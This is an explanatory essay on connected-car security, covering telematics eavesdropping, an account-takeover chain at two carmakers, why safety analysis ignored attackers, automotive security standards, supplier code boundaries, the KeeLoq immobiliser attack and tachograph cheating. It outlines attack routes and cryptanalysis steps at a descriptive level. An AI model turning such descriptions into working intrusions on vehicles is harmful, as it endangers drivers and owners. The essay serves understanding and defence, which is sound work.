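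Other carmakers had similar services. Checkoway and colleagues list Ford's Sync, Toyota's Safety Connect, BMW Assist and Mercedes-Benz's mbrace alongside OnStar, and group their features into safety, diagnostics, theft prevention and convenience. The telematics unit in their test car could use satellite positioning and a cabin microphone. *Wired* reported in September 2015 that the car was a 2009 Chevrolet Impala, not the Malibu that Valasek and Miller had heard about, and that the unit was OnStar's.

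### An eavesdropping case in 2003

The microphone had already been used in a way its designers did not intend. In *The Company v. United States*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in November 2003, the FBI wanted to listen to conversations in a suspect's car through the car's telematics system, run by a company the court did not name.

The system had a microphone so the driver could talk to an operator. It also had a recovery mode for stolen cars, which let the operator open a call and listen to the people inside without alerting them. Both features are reasonable, but together they allow someone outside to bug the car. The FBI obtained court orders requiring the company to use the recovery mode on a suspect's car. The company complied at first and then objected.

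The appeals court sided with the company by two votes to one. American wiretapping law requires a company's assistance to cause "a minimum of interference" with its service. While the FBI was listening, the car's emergency functions did not work, so a driver who pressed the emergency button would not have reached the operator. The majority considered this far more than a minimum. It did not rule that eavesdropping through a car was unlawful in itself, so the result might have been different if the system had allowed eavesdropping and emergency calls at the same time.

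Carmakers could have learned from this case that a telematics unit can be used against the people in the car, and for purposes other than its stated one. Eight years later the researchers recorded conversations through the same kind of microphone. But in the earlier case the FBI had a judge's order and went through the company that legitimately ran the system. An engineer who read about the case could have concluded that it was a question for lawyers, and it didn't show that a stranger could take over the unit, let alone use it to reach the brakes.

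### The links continue outside the car

A phone app extends the chain of connected units beyond the telematics unit to the carmaker's servers. When the owner taps a command in the app, the servers check the account and send the command to the car. The servers are also connected to customer databases, employee tools and companies that provide part of the service.

A weakness in one of these can affect several brands. Forrester's *Vehicle Security* describes a flaw found in late 2022 in SiriusXM's connected-vehicle service. The flaw had a broad impact because so many cars used the service. Reports in 2023 described flaws in the servers behind the telematics systems of 16 manufacturers.

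Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology looked for a general pattern in automotive software flaws. They published their study, *Mapping the Landscape of Software Vulnerabilities in Connected Vehicles*, in the Software Quality Journal in September 2026. They collected 413 reported flaws from January 2022 to September 2024 (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*), mainly from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. They sorted the flaws by the kind of software affected, severity and the stage of development at which the mistake arose.

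External applications, which include apps and online services, accounted for 36.2 percent of the flaws, or about 150, chip systems and embedded software for 23.5 percent, and telematics for 14.8 percent. In *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026), the university says that the share in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since the previous decade, which implies that it was somewhat above 12 percent before. The share also rose when the researchers applied the earlier study's method to the new data, so the increase does not appear to come only from a change in how they sorted the flaws. The group's previous study, *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), had found a similar shift from embedded software to external applications between 2018 and 2024.

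The title of the university's announcement, *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car*, is fair if it refers to the largest single category, external applications. But chip systems, embedded software and telematics together made up slightly more, at 38.3 percent, so flaws inside the car have not become rare. The shares also depend on what researchers choose to examine and what companies disclose. Anyone with a phone can study an app, but studying a brake ECU requires equipment and often a spare unit.

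The counts don't measure how many cars an attacker could take over, either. About 45 percent of the flaws were rated high severity, but Öz reports that only 17 automotive-relevant flaws from the period appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Basu stressed that a reported flaw may not be exploitable remotely or give access to driving controls.

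Cloud services can also do harm without any command reaching the car. Delaryd (2026) recalls in *Uppkopplade bilar öppnar dörren för hackare* that in December 2024, data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas was found to have been accessible on the internet for months. The cars had sent the data, which included exact positions and the owners' home addresses, to a cloud service the manufacturer used to collect data from vehicles on the road. Basu told the university that the weaknesses in such systems were surprisingly basic, such as passwords that nobody had changed since installation.

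### Two car brands in November 2026

A case with that weakness became public a few weeks later. Security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry found they could take over customers' accounts at two car brands and use them to unlock the cars and start their engines. The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026) summarises their work in the United States and Australia. The researchers have not named the brands.

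Shah owned one of the cars. In his own account of the Australian systems, *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (2026), he starts from the question of which servers his phone contacted when he unlocked it. The route that he and Curry found passed through several systems, each with an ordinary purpose:

1. Public websites in Australia let anyone look up a car's identification number from its number plate. People use them to check the history of a used car, and Shah does not regard them as a security flaw.
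2. An internal tool for the carmaker's staff could find the customer who belonged to an identification number, along with the customer's e-mail address. The tool was on the public internet, and many of its functions required only keys that were in the code of its login page.
3. A separate identity system managed the customers' accounts. The researchers found an administrator's login for it in code that the carmaker's website sent to every visitor. It was meant for a test system.
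4. The identity system issued the digital tokens that the phone app used to prove who the customer was. The servers accepted commands to the car from anyone with a valid token.

The staff tool could not unlock or start a car. It could add a second user to an account or generate access codes, but Shah writes that none of this gave the researchers remote control. An engineer who reviewed the tool by itself might therefore have considered it fairly harmless. It became dangerous when combined with the identity system, much as the radio in the six-unit car became dangerous at step 5.

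The carmaker had put extensive filters in front of the identity system, and Shah credits somebody there with real effort. He suspects that the company knew the system was fragile and kept it on the internet for business reasons. In the United States, the filter and the server behind it interpreted the same web address differently, so a request that passed the filter as harmless opened an administrator's page on the server. That page still had its default password, despite instructions in the software's guide to remove or protect the page before customers start using the system.

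The Hacker News reports that the researchers changed the e-mail address and password of a test account, signed in through the normal app and unlocked the car while its owner stood beside it. They then started and stopped the engine and locked the car again. They believed they could open a session for any customer on the affected American servers, but they sent commands only to cars they owned or had permission to use. They said that by also using the Australian route, they could have sent commands to unlock and start the brands' cars in Australia, the United States and Canada.

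The owner's app would have given little warning, because the owner stayed logged in and the researchers could redirect the account's alerts to their own phone.

In this attack, the car received a genuine command from the carmaker's server. The attack did not compromise the car's internal network or run an unauthorized program on any ECU, so the stricter separation between radio and brakes that Basu recommends would not have prevented it. The attack was limited to what the app could do, and the researchers did not show that they could operate the brakes of a moving car. Nordqvist points out that protecting customers' accounts and restricting the commands a remote service can issue are different parts of the problem from separating systems within the vehicle.

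The 2011 phone attack required unusual skill and worked on one model, whereas Shah's background is in websites and he did not need to take a car apart. A flaw in a central server can also expose every customer at once, but the carmaker can repair it centrally. Both American systems were fixed about two hours after the researchers reported the problem, while Fiat Chrysler took two years to get its repair into nearly all the recalled vehicles.

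## Why safety analysis left out deliberate attack

Carmakers had a procedure, hazard analysis, that could have revealed the path from the radio to the brakes before a car went on sale. Engineers used it to work out how a design could hurt somebody, and they took this work seriously. But with the two methods they relied on most, they started from parts that fail and treated the failures as chance events.

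### A brake controller, part by part

The US military introduced failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the late 1940s, and Ford brought it into car design in the 1970s. A team lists the parts of a system and asks how each could fail and what the failure would do to the car. The team scores every failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect. It then multiplies the three scores and gives attention first to the failures with the highest results.

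A short analysis of an anti-lock brake ECU might look like this (the scores are invented).

| Part and failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel-speed sensor: wire breaks | Anti-lock function switches off, warning lamp lights | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Wheel-speed sensor: reads too low | ECU releases the brake at a wheel that is turning normally | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |
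| Release valve: sticks open | One wheel hardly brakes | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |
| Processor: calculates wrongly | Brakes may release at several wheels | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

The team would start with the sensor that reads too low. If the engineers programmed the ECU to compare all four wheel speeds, the detection score might fall from 4 to 2 and the product from 96 to 48.

The FMEA table has no row for a false command to release the brakes, because no part fails when one arrives. A team could have added the row anyway, scoring it 10 for severity and, because the ECU can't distinguish a false command from a real one, 10 for detection. But teams base the occurrence score on warranty returns and experience with earlier models, and there were no known attacks on those. An occurrence score of 1 gives a product of 100, barely above the faulty sensor's. If somebody published a working attack tool, the occurrence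 score might rise to 10 and the product to 1,000.

Analysing the telematics unit would probably not have helped either. Carmakers usually analyse each system separately, and the obvious failures of a telematics unit, a missed emergency call and an unnecessary one, do not involve the brakes.

### From an accident back to its causes

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, starting with one event that must not happen and working back to its possible causes. Engineers at Bell Labs developed it in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

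Suppose the event is "the ECU releases all four brakes while the driver is pressing the pedal". The ECU has two processors. The main one controls the valves, and the second repeats the main one's calculations and cuts power to the valves if the results differ.

1. The engineers ask what must happen immediately before the event. The main processor must wrongly command a release, and the second processor must fail to intervene. Both are necessary, so an AND gate joins them.
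2. They look for causes of each. The main processor might go wrong because of damaged memory, a dip in its supply voltage or a faulty circuit. Any one of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them.
3. They continue until they reach faults whose frequency they know from tests or field records.
4. They calculate back up the tree. At an OR gate they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when these are small. At an AND gate they multiply them.

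If the three causes have hourly probabilities of 5, 3 and 2 in 100,000, the main processor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the second processor has the same chance of failing, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

Real processors are much more reliable than this, but the multiplication is valid, and it explains why engineers like redundancy, since two mediocre parts can do the job of one extremely good part. One in 100 million per hour is also the strictest limit that the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, later set for random hardware failures. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), a general standard usually called IEC 61508, allowed designers of continuously operating systems to claim at best one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

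### Two faults at once

Multiplying the probabilities of two faults to get the chance of both is valid only if the faults are independent. Safety engineers knew this and looked for accidental links between them.

One reason the simple calculation can be wrong is a hidden fault. If a failure of the second processor can go unnoticed for up to 500 hours, that processor will be out of action about 2.5 percent of the time. An error in the main processor will then go uncorrected about once in 400,000 hours, which is 250 times as often as the simple calculation suggests. Engineers therefore make such controllers test themselves whenever the car starts.

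Both processors can also fail from a shared cause, such as water in the housing or a failing power supply. If only 1 percent of the main processor's faults have a cause that also disables the second processor, both will fail about once in a million hours. That is 100 times the rate expected if their faults were independent. Engineers can reduce this risk with separate power supplies or different types of chip.

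An attacker is a shared cause of failure that these precautions don't address. Someone who can reprogram both processors can make both fail at will. A false command might be enough without any reprogramming, because the second processor would repeat the calculation with the same command and agree that the brakes should release.

Deliberate attacks also differ from random faults in timing and scale. A million cars that each run for an hour a day accumulate 365 million hours a year, so at a rate of 1 in 100 million per hour, random faults would release the brakes in three or four cars a year. These failures would happen in different places on different days. If braking is critical during only 1 percent of driving time, most would also happen at a fairly harmless moment. An attacker can wait until the car is going fast, and can run the same program in every car within reach on the same afternoon.

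Engineers could not simply replace 1 in 100 million with a better number, because the frequency of attacks depends on who wants to attack, what they would gain and what other people have published. That frequency can be zero for 15 years and then jump within a week.

### What investigators looked for in Toyota's throttles

The US government's inquiry into unintended acceleration in Toyotas was probably the most thorough public search for dangerous faults in a car's electronics. NASA's engineers reviewed more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to strong electromagnetic interference. In their 2011 report, they described two hypothetical ways the electronics could open the throttle wide without recording a fault code.

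One was a double fault in the accelerator pedal. The pedal had two position sensors so that the ECU could compare them, and the faults would have had to produce particular resistances in a particular order. In one failed pedal, NASA found that a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that grows out of tin plating, had connected the outputs of the two sensors, so they were not fully independent. But NASA saw no sign in the warranty records that the complete double fault was occurring on the road.

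The other was a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring processor failed to notice. NASA found none but couldn't rule one out. In a 2013 trial over a fatal Camry crash in Oklahoma, Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, argued that Toyota had put throttle control and several of the safety checks into the same software task, so that one corrupted bit of memory could disable all of them. Toyota disputed this, but the jury found against the company.

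NASA and Barr both looked for accidental faults, though they disagreed about how likely those were. A maliciously reprogrammed ECU would also have fitted NASA's second scenario. It would have been hard to find by examining Toyota's original code, because the malicious changes would not have been in that code.

The National Academies committee, which conducted the other half of the inquiry, considered deliberate attack. In March 2011, it heard from the researchers who had just taken over a car by telephone. In its 2012 report, the committee listed unauthorised access among the dangers of car electronics and advised NHTSA to set up a standing panel of outside experts in software and electronics. NHTSA had struggled to answer the public's questions about electronic faults, and it was little better prepared for questions about attackers.

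### The brake-line argument

Engineers had a respectable reason to leave attackers out of the analysis. It has three premises.

1. To send a false message to the brakes, somebody must connect to the wiring inside the car.
2. Anybody who can do that can cause the same harm more simply, by cutting a brake line.
3. Locks and the fear of being caught already deter most such people.

If all three are true, securing the network costs money and saves hardly anyone. This argument was sound for an unconnected car of 1990. A murderer might have preferred software, since a hidden program leaves less evidence than a cut brake pipe and can wait until the car is moving fast. But preparing it would have taken months of expert work, and murderers willing and able to do that must have been extremely rare, so carmakers were right to spend their safety money on airbags instead.

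A cellular link makes the first premise false. Checkoway and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can use it from any distance and largely anonymously. The link also carries data in both directions and can address a single car. The third premise fails too, because a locked door does not deter somebody in another country. The second premise remains true, but it now concerns a different group of people. An attacker who needs ten minutes to reach each car and cut its brake line would have to work nonstop for 19 years to sabotage a million cars.

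The argument had weakened even for cars without a phone link once mechanics began connecting internet-linked laptops to them. It depended on the attacker being the person with access to the car, but an attacker needed only to infect the laptop of a mechanic who meant no harm.

General Motors had been selling cars with a cellular link since 1996, so the first premise needed checking for those cars long before critics brought up the brake lines in 2010.

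### Malice in the safety standards, 1994 to 2018

Standards might have prompted carmakers to consider deliberate attack. MISRA, the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, grew out of a car software project that the British government's SafeIT research programme supported in the early 1990s. It published its *Development Guidelines for Vehicle Based Software* in November 1994. ISO adopted them almost unchanged in 2000 as *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software*, whose scope is "safety-related guidelines".

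*Automotive Software Engineering Using the MISRA Guidelines* (Ward and Kendall, 2000) described how a British carmaker used the guidelines when buying an electronic system from an American supplier, and summarised their purpose as "safe and reliable" software. The guidelines graded a failure by how well the driver could still control the car, and required more careful development where control would be difficult. This measure is sensible for accidents but offers less guidance about an attacker, who can choose a moment when the driver has no time to react.

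The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 explicitly excludes precautions to prevent malicious people, whom it calls "unauthorized persons", from damaging a safety system or otherwise impairing its safety. Leaving these precautions out is reasonable if another standard covers them. Nuclear plants and chemical works also had fences and guards. The car industry had no comparable guide to security until 2016.

The second edition, published in April 2010, partly reversed this (IEC 2010). It required engineers to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" during hazard analysis, but precautions against such actions remained outside its scope. Koscher and his colleagues presented their attack on the brakes a month later, so the 2010 experiments can't have prompted the change.

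*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* examines the wording of the new requirements. If engineers judge an attack reasonably foreseeable, they "should" analyse the threat, and if they find threats, they "should" look for vulnerabilities. Both steps are recommendations, since standards use "shall" for obligations. The paper also uses the example of a chemical reactor to describe three ways an intruder can undermine a safety case. The intruder can create a hazard by overheating the reactor, make a known hazard more frequent, so that overheating expected once a year happens every day, or disable the system that should shut the reactor down. The second is a particular problem for fault trees, because the calculation may have been correct until the intruder changed the frequencies.

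Carmakers got their own version of IEC 61508 in November 2011, three months after the paper on the telephone attack. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), or ISO 26262, covers hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electronics. It does not mention security, and it omits the requirement to consider malevolent actions, which IEC 61508 included by then. Even if ISO 26262 had covered deliberate attacks, it would have come too late for the cars in the experiments, because it exempted systems already in development.

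Even if an engineer had argued that an ECU obeying a false command is malfunctioning, the method for rating hazards would still have given misleading results. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the severity of a hazard, the driver's ability to control it, and the exposure, meaning how common the dangerous driving situation is. Together these give an integrity level from A to D, where D demands the most care. Take a loss of braking that would probably be fatal and that hardly any driver could control. It gets level B if it is dangerous only in a situation that takes up less than 1 percent of driving time, such as a steep mountain descent, and level D if the situation takes up more than 10 percent. The lower rating makes no sense when an attacker can follow the car's position and wait until it reaches the descent.

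The second edition of ISO 26262 contains an annex on how safety work might interact with cybersecurity, which ISO (2018) labelled "informative", so a company can comply with the standard without following the annex. The edition requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity staff. Its introduction still describes functional safety as concerned with systematic failures and random hardware failures. Another part covers analysing dependent failures and letting more and less critical elements share a system. Engineers could naturally ask there whether a telematics unit could take over the brakes, if they counted an attacker among the shared causes.

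Some British engineers wanted a closer connection between safety and security. PAS 11281, a guide from the British standards body (BSI, 2018), listed changes to the wording of ISO 26262 and gave an example of how security might affect integrity levels.

### Research that had already joined the two fields

The ideas needed for a better method were available in the 1990s. Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson proposed in *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992) that a safety failure does harm directly, while a security failure makes it easier for somebody else to do harm. By this definition, a flaw in a telematics unit is a security failure that can lead to a safety failure in the brakes.

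Reliability engineers measure how much time passes before a system fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Bev Littlewood and colleagues suggested measuring security by how much effort an attacker spends before breaching a system. Effort could include money, skill and equipment as well as time. They acknowledged that they lacked the data to do this properly.

Bruce Schneier's article *Attack Trees* (1999) adapted the fault tree. The diagram looks much the same, but the arithmetic can be quite different. In the example below, an attacker wants to release a car's brakes, and the figures are in weeks of expert work.

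- Getting into the car takes 30 weeks by telephone or 6 weeks through a workshop adapter. At this OR gate, a sensible attacker takes the cheaper route, so the cost is 6.
- The attacker must also work out the brake commands, which takes 10 weeks. At this AND gate the costs add up, to 16.

In a fault tree, a second necessary event can make an accident 10,000 times less likely. Here, a second necessary step takes the attacker 10 more weeks, and only once for all cars of that model. Making the telephone attack twice as hard would not help, because the attacker wasn't going to use it. To increase the total time, the carmaker has to protect the workshop adapter or the brake commands.

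Car engineers did not take up this research, partly because they hardly needed it until telematics arrived. It also came largely from people who worked on military, aviation or general computer systems, which somebody plausibly wanted to attack. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher's *Impact of security on safety* says that safety and security often had separate regulation, standards, culture and engineering. The lack of data that Littlewood described was a further obstacle, since a manager who asked for a failure rate could not get an equivalent figure for attacks.

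In practice, the standards may have mattered more than any of this. An engineer who followed IEC 61508 in 2000 could correctly say that dealing with attackers was someone else's responsibility, but few carmakers had anyone responsible for it.

The technical gap between safety analysis and security analysis was quite small. In *Enhancement of Automotive Penetration Testing with Threat Analyses Results*, Dürrwang, Braun and colleagues (2018) noted that safety and security teams conventionally carry out separate analyses, and proposed one extra step to connect them. The safety team combines each hazard it has already found with ten phrases, such as "insertion of message", "triggering of (diagnostic) function" and "manipulation of firmware". For the hazard "all four brakes release", the phrase "insertion of message" leads the team to ask who can send a release command. The phrases come from an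 older safety technique that other researchers had already extended to security. A team in the 1990s could have combined hazards with phrases like these on paper.

### Guidebook, standard and law, 2016 to 2026

SAE International published a cybersecurity guidebook for vehicles, J3061, in January 2016, six months after the Jeep recall. It recommended several methods for analysing threats, but Dürrwang and colleagues found them poorly suited to safety. One came from corporate IT management. Another sorted threats by security goals, so a security engineer had to judge whether a threat could also cause an accident.

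*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) replaced the guidebook. It defines risk by an attack's feasibility and impact, and uses no failure rate. Engineers can estimate feasibility from the time, expertise, equipment and access an attacker would need, which is close to what Littlewood's group had proposed 28 years earlier.

The standard describes the work for one "item" at a time, such as the braking system. It does not specify how a carmaker should distribute functions among the items, and it excludes systems outside the vehicle, such as the carmaker's servers. Engineers could therefore miss a danger that arises only from several systems in combination, although they are supposed to examine each item's interfaces.

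*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current consolidated text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), goes further on both points and is law in the countries that apply it. A carmaker must assess how parts of the vehicle interact with each other and with outside systems. It also needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its security management. An approval authority must test a vehicle, and must refuse approval if the maker has ignored any threat on a long list. Many of the listed threats correspond to attacks that researchers had demonstrated.

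| Demonstrated attack | Threat on the list | Response in the regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False brake messages on the CAN bus | Malicious internal messages | Consider measures to detect them |
| Doctored song on a CD | Infected media connected to the vehicle | Apply security controls to external interfaces |
| Infected workshop adapter | Diagnostic access used for an attack | Apply security controls to external interfaces |
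| Altered firmware in the Jeep's radio | Compromised software updates | Use secure update procedures |

The response to false CAN messages is the weakest of these. Carmakers must verify messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment, but they only have to consider detecting false messages inside the car. A stricter rule would presumably have forced many carmakers to redesign their networks.

The regulation became compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024, in markets including the European Union and Japan, according to Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant?*. The second deadline ended EU sales of some older models. In 2024 Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman there, but continued to sell them elsewhere. Volkswagen had already dropped its small Up because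 a new electronic architecture would have cost too much.

The regulation made allowances for old designs. For types approved before July 2024, a maker that could not have followed the new management process could instead show that it had adequately considered security during development. If a listed countermeasure was technically impossible, the maker could use another. But a company could hardly use the first allowance for a car it had designed without considering attackers. Porsche and Volkswagen could have redesigned the electronics, but apparently decided that models near the end of production would not earn back the cost.

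The framework is still changing in 2026. The British approval authority's page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, updated in May, describes the requirements of UN Regulation No. 155 as closely matching ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO and SAE are reviewing. France has proposed amendments for vehicles that another company converts after approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' page *UN Regulation No. 155*, which tracks the negotiations. The United States does not apply the regulation, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

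Under the UN rules, a carmaker's security duties continue until the last car of a type is off the road. In a document that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for May, Germany asked what should happen to the cars if the manufacturer goes out of business before then.

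## How suppliers, costs and the lack of attackers limited what carmakers saw

A carmaker looking for the flaws reported in 2011 would have had trouble reading the software in its own cars, because other companies had written much of it. Carmakers bought ECUs much as they bought mechanical parts such as hinges. Checkoway and colleagues, who discussed their results with the industry, concluded that this approach may have suited mechanical parts but no longer suited computers that strangers could reach.

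### Buying a computer like a hinge

To buy a part, the carmaker writes a specification and signs a contract with a supplier. The supplier designs the part, tests it against the specification and delivers it finished. The carmaker then has to make it work with the rest of the car, which engineers call integration.

Buying to a specification works well for a hinge. The specification gives the dimensions, the load and the number of times the door must open before the hinge wears out. The carmaker can measure a sample, load it until it breaks and saw it in half. A hinge that passes these tests is very unlikely to have functions that the carmaker did not request.

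The specification for an ECU lists what the unit must do, and tests can confirm each item but not that the unit does nothing else. A CD player that also accepts new firmware from a disc will pass every test of whether it plays music.

An engineer would normally find an extra function like that by reading the source code, the version of a program that people write and can understand. Checkoway and colleagues learned that carmakers often had no access to it. Suppliers were reluctant to hand it over because it was their main advantage in dealing with the carmaker. Carmakers also changed suppliers, so ECUs that did the same job in different model years could have completely different source code. An engineer who had examined one year's unit might have to start again with the next.

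General Motors' first reaction to the attacks suggests how much a carmaker could rely on the specification. In UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Honored for Pioneering Car Cybersecurity Work*, Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego half of the team, recalled the company's people telling him, "There's no way to make the brake controller turn off the brakes." The researchers had done it by sending the controller random messages until they found a test mode, in which they could release the brake pressure or hold it at full. Savage thought knowing how the system was supposed to work put General Motors at a disadvantage to his team, which knew only what the car did.

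But the researchers had no source code either. They extracted the firmware from the ECUs and reverse-engineered it, and sending random messages to a brake controller doesn't require source code. A carmaker could have hired people to do the same and given them the specifications, which would have made the work easier. So the way carmakers bought ECUs helps explain why ordinary testing missed the flaws, but not why nobody ordered a different kind of testing.

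### Flaws where two companies' code met

Checkoway and colleagues noticed that virtually all the flaws they had found lay at the boundaries between code from different organisations.

| Route into the car | Code on one side | Code on the other | What went wrong between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone call | Airbiquity's modem software | Custom code in the telematics unit | The custom code assumed short messages |
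| Bluetooth | A ready-made Bluetooth package | Custom code in the telematics unit | The custom code did not check that data would fit |
| Workshop adapter | Standard Linux configuration scripts | The adapter's own configuration protocol | The adapter let commands through to Linux along with the settings |
| Disc with new firmware | An old function in the supplier's code | The carmaker's own way of updating the player | The carmaker apparently didn't know about the function |

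The phone call shows how such a flaw can survive competent testing. Airbiquity's modem could deliver messages of up to 1,024 bytes, while the custom code that received them assumed about 100 at most. Each company involved would probably have tested its own part:

- Airbiquity would have checked that the modem delivers messages of any length up to 1,024 bytes, and it does.
- The authors of the custom code would have tried every command in the specification. These are all short, so they all work.
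- The carmaker would have called the finished car from its own call centre, which sends only those commands.

A 100-byte command takes about 5 seconds to arrive, and a full-length message takes 49. Nobody testing the emergency call would have had a reason to send the longer one. A line of code that rejects oversized messages would have fixed the vulnerability, but only someone who knew both the command length and the maximum message length would have seen the need for it. The researchers found no flaw in the modem itself.

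This pattern is suggestive, but it may partly reflect where the researchers looked. They concentrated on code that handles data from outside, which in a unit with a lot of bought-in software is also where different companies' code tends to meet. The mistakes in the telematics unit's identity check fit the pattern less well, since they look like ordinary errors within one program. Checkoway and colleagues acknowledged that all kinds of software have problems where different companies' code meets, but they thought the car industry was especially prone to them because the company that joined the parts together often couldn't read the code on either side.

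### Specified in 2005, on the road in 2025

Carmakers typically took three or four years to develop a model and had to choose many of its suppliers early in that period. They might then build the model for five years, and owners might drive the last cars for another 10 to 15 years. A telematics unit that engineers specified in 2005 could therefore still be answering calls in 2025.

Technology outside the car changed much faster. Few people in 2005 had a phone that ran downloaded apps, but by 2011 the researchers had attacked a car through such a phone. Their equipment was cheap and easy to buy, consisting mainly of laptops, a sound card, an adapter for the CAN bus and, for some experiments, a radio that software could set to almost any signal. An engineer planning the first OnStar unit in the mid-1990s could hardly have expected students to own such a radio.

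General Motors had already seen a phone network change faster than its cars. American carriers were allowed to switch off their analogue networks from February 2008, and OnStar stopped serving cars with analogue-only equipment at the start of that year, when some of them were only about five years old.

Slow development is a fair excuse for not anticipating a particular attack, but a weaker one for leaving out a way to correct the software later, because a product used for 15 years needs that ability more than one replaced after three. Microsoft began sending PCs monthly security updates in 2003, while carmakers usually had to ask owners to visit a dealer for a software fix.

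### Thieves and the engine immobiliser

The key of an ordinary family car used cryptography every time the driver started the engine, so car engineers were not simply ignorant of security.

Vehicles were fairly easy to steal in the early 1990s, and governments pressed manufacturers to prevent theft, as the barrister Stephen Mason (2012) recounts. The main result was the engine immobiliser, which keeps the engine from starting until the car has verified a secret held in a chip in the key. *The Engine Immobilizer*, a working paper on the policy, dates the European Union's requirement for immobilisers in all new cars to 1998.

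Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimated that immobilisers reduced car theft by 40 percent, after allowing for thieves who turned to cars without one. An immobiliser cost about 50 euros, and 34 cars had to have one to prevent a single theft, so each prevented theft cost about 1,700 euros. Their earlier working paper had put the reduction at 50 percent and the cost per prevented theft at some 1,500 euros, which they described as a fraction of the benefit to society. Immobilisers were worth the cost even at the lower estimate of 40 percent.

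The cryptography was often mediocre. Several carmakers reportedly used KeeLoq, a cipher from the 1980s that is cheap to build into a key. Nobody published an analysis of it until February 2007. *A Practical Attack on KeeLoq* (Indesteege, Keller and colleagues, 2008) showed how to recover a car key's secret.

KeeLoq scrambles a 32-bit number in 528 identical rounds, each using one bit of a 64-bit secret key. Its weakness is that the key bits repeat in the same order every 64 rounds. If an attacker has two inputs, and 64 rounds turn the first into the second, then the two scrambled results are related in the same way once the attacker removes the last 16 rounds by guessing 16 bits of the key. The attacker then has to solve only 64 rounds instead of 528.

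An attacker can find such a pair by collecting enough inputs. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion ordered pairs, each with about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being suitable, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one suitable pair. The attack needs about 2^44.5 scrambling operations, while trying every key would need 2^64. The researchers' program took 7.8 days on 64 processor cores. Trying every key at the same speed would take roughly 16,000 years.

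An attacker can collect the inputs by holding a reader near the key for 65 minutes, because the chip answers any challenge without checking who sent it. The calculation then takes about two days on 10,000 euros' worth of computers. This is too much trouble for most car thieves. But carmakers could derive individual keys from a master secret in two ways, and with one of them, breaking a single key reveals the master secret, which makes the effort more worthwhile.

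In 2007, Wolf and colleagues recommended keys of at least 80 bits for immobilisers and considered 64 bits enough only for short-term security. They noted that carmakers published hardly anything about the security they used. Indesteege and colleagues met the same secrecy when they tried to confirm which manufacturers used KeeLoq. It may have delayed attacks, but it also kept the industry from getting outside criticism of the cipher for about 20 years.

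In the 2011 experiments, the researchers bypassed the immobiliser without breaking the cipher. Their program in the telematics unit sent false versions of the messages that ECUs exchange when the car starts. The designers had prepared for a thief with the wrong key, but not for one who already controlled another ECU.

### Tuners, odometers and truck drivers

Carmakers also knew that some of their own customers worked against them. An owner who tuned an engine could burn it out while it was still under warranty, and sellers of used cars turned back the odometer. Seed and key can't have stopped either practice, since Wolf and colleagues still listed both as problems in 2007.

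The best evidence on such a contest comes from trucks. European law requires most heavy trucks to have a tachograph, which records the vehicle's speed and the driver's hours, so that tired drivers can't keep going. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, studied tachograph cheating for the British government in 1997 and 1998. He analysed 1,060 convictions in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* and found that about 70 percent involved no tampering. In a common trick, two drivers met halfway between two cities, swapped trucks and put in fresh paper charts, so that each seemed to have spent every other night away from home.

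Tachographs became easier to tamper with when they became electronic. In the older type, a rotating cable drove the instrument, and a driver who jammed it was likely to break the cable or strip the gears. The electronic type counts pulses from a sensor in the gearbox. Unscrewing the sensor by 2 millimetres stops the pulses, and the truck appears to be parked. Sensors had a seal to prevent this, but drivers bribed fitters to wind the sealing wire the wrong way so that it would loosen instead of breaking. Some trucks had a hidden device, controlled from a key fob, that reduced the recorded speed by 10 or 20 percent, or to zero.

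Anderson attributed a tenfold rise in convictions for tampering with the tachograph's supply to the change from mechanical to electronic equipment. Among convicted drivers, 23 percent had interfered with the supply to an electronic tachograph and 2 percent with the supply to a mechanical one. Part of that gap may come from how many trucks had each type, but the methods make it plausible that electronics made cheating easier. Some drivers cheated at considerable risk to themselves. In one truck model, the anti-lock brakes shared a fuse with the tachograph, and many drivers still replaced the fuse with a blown one.

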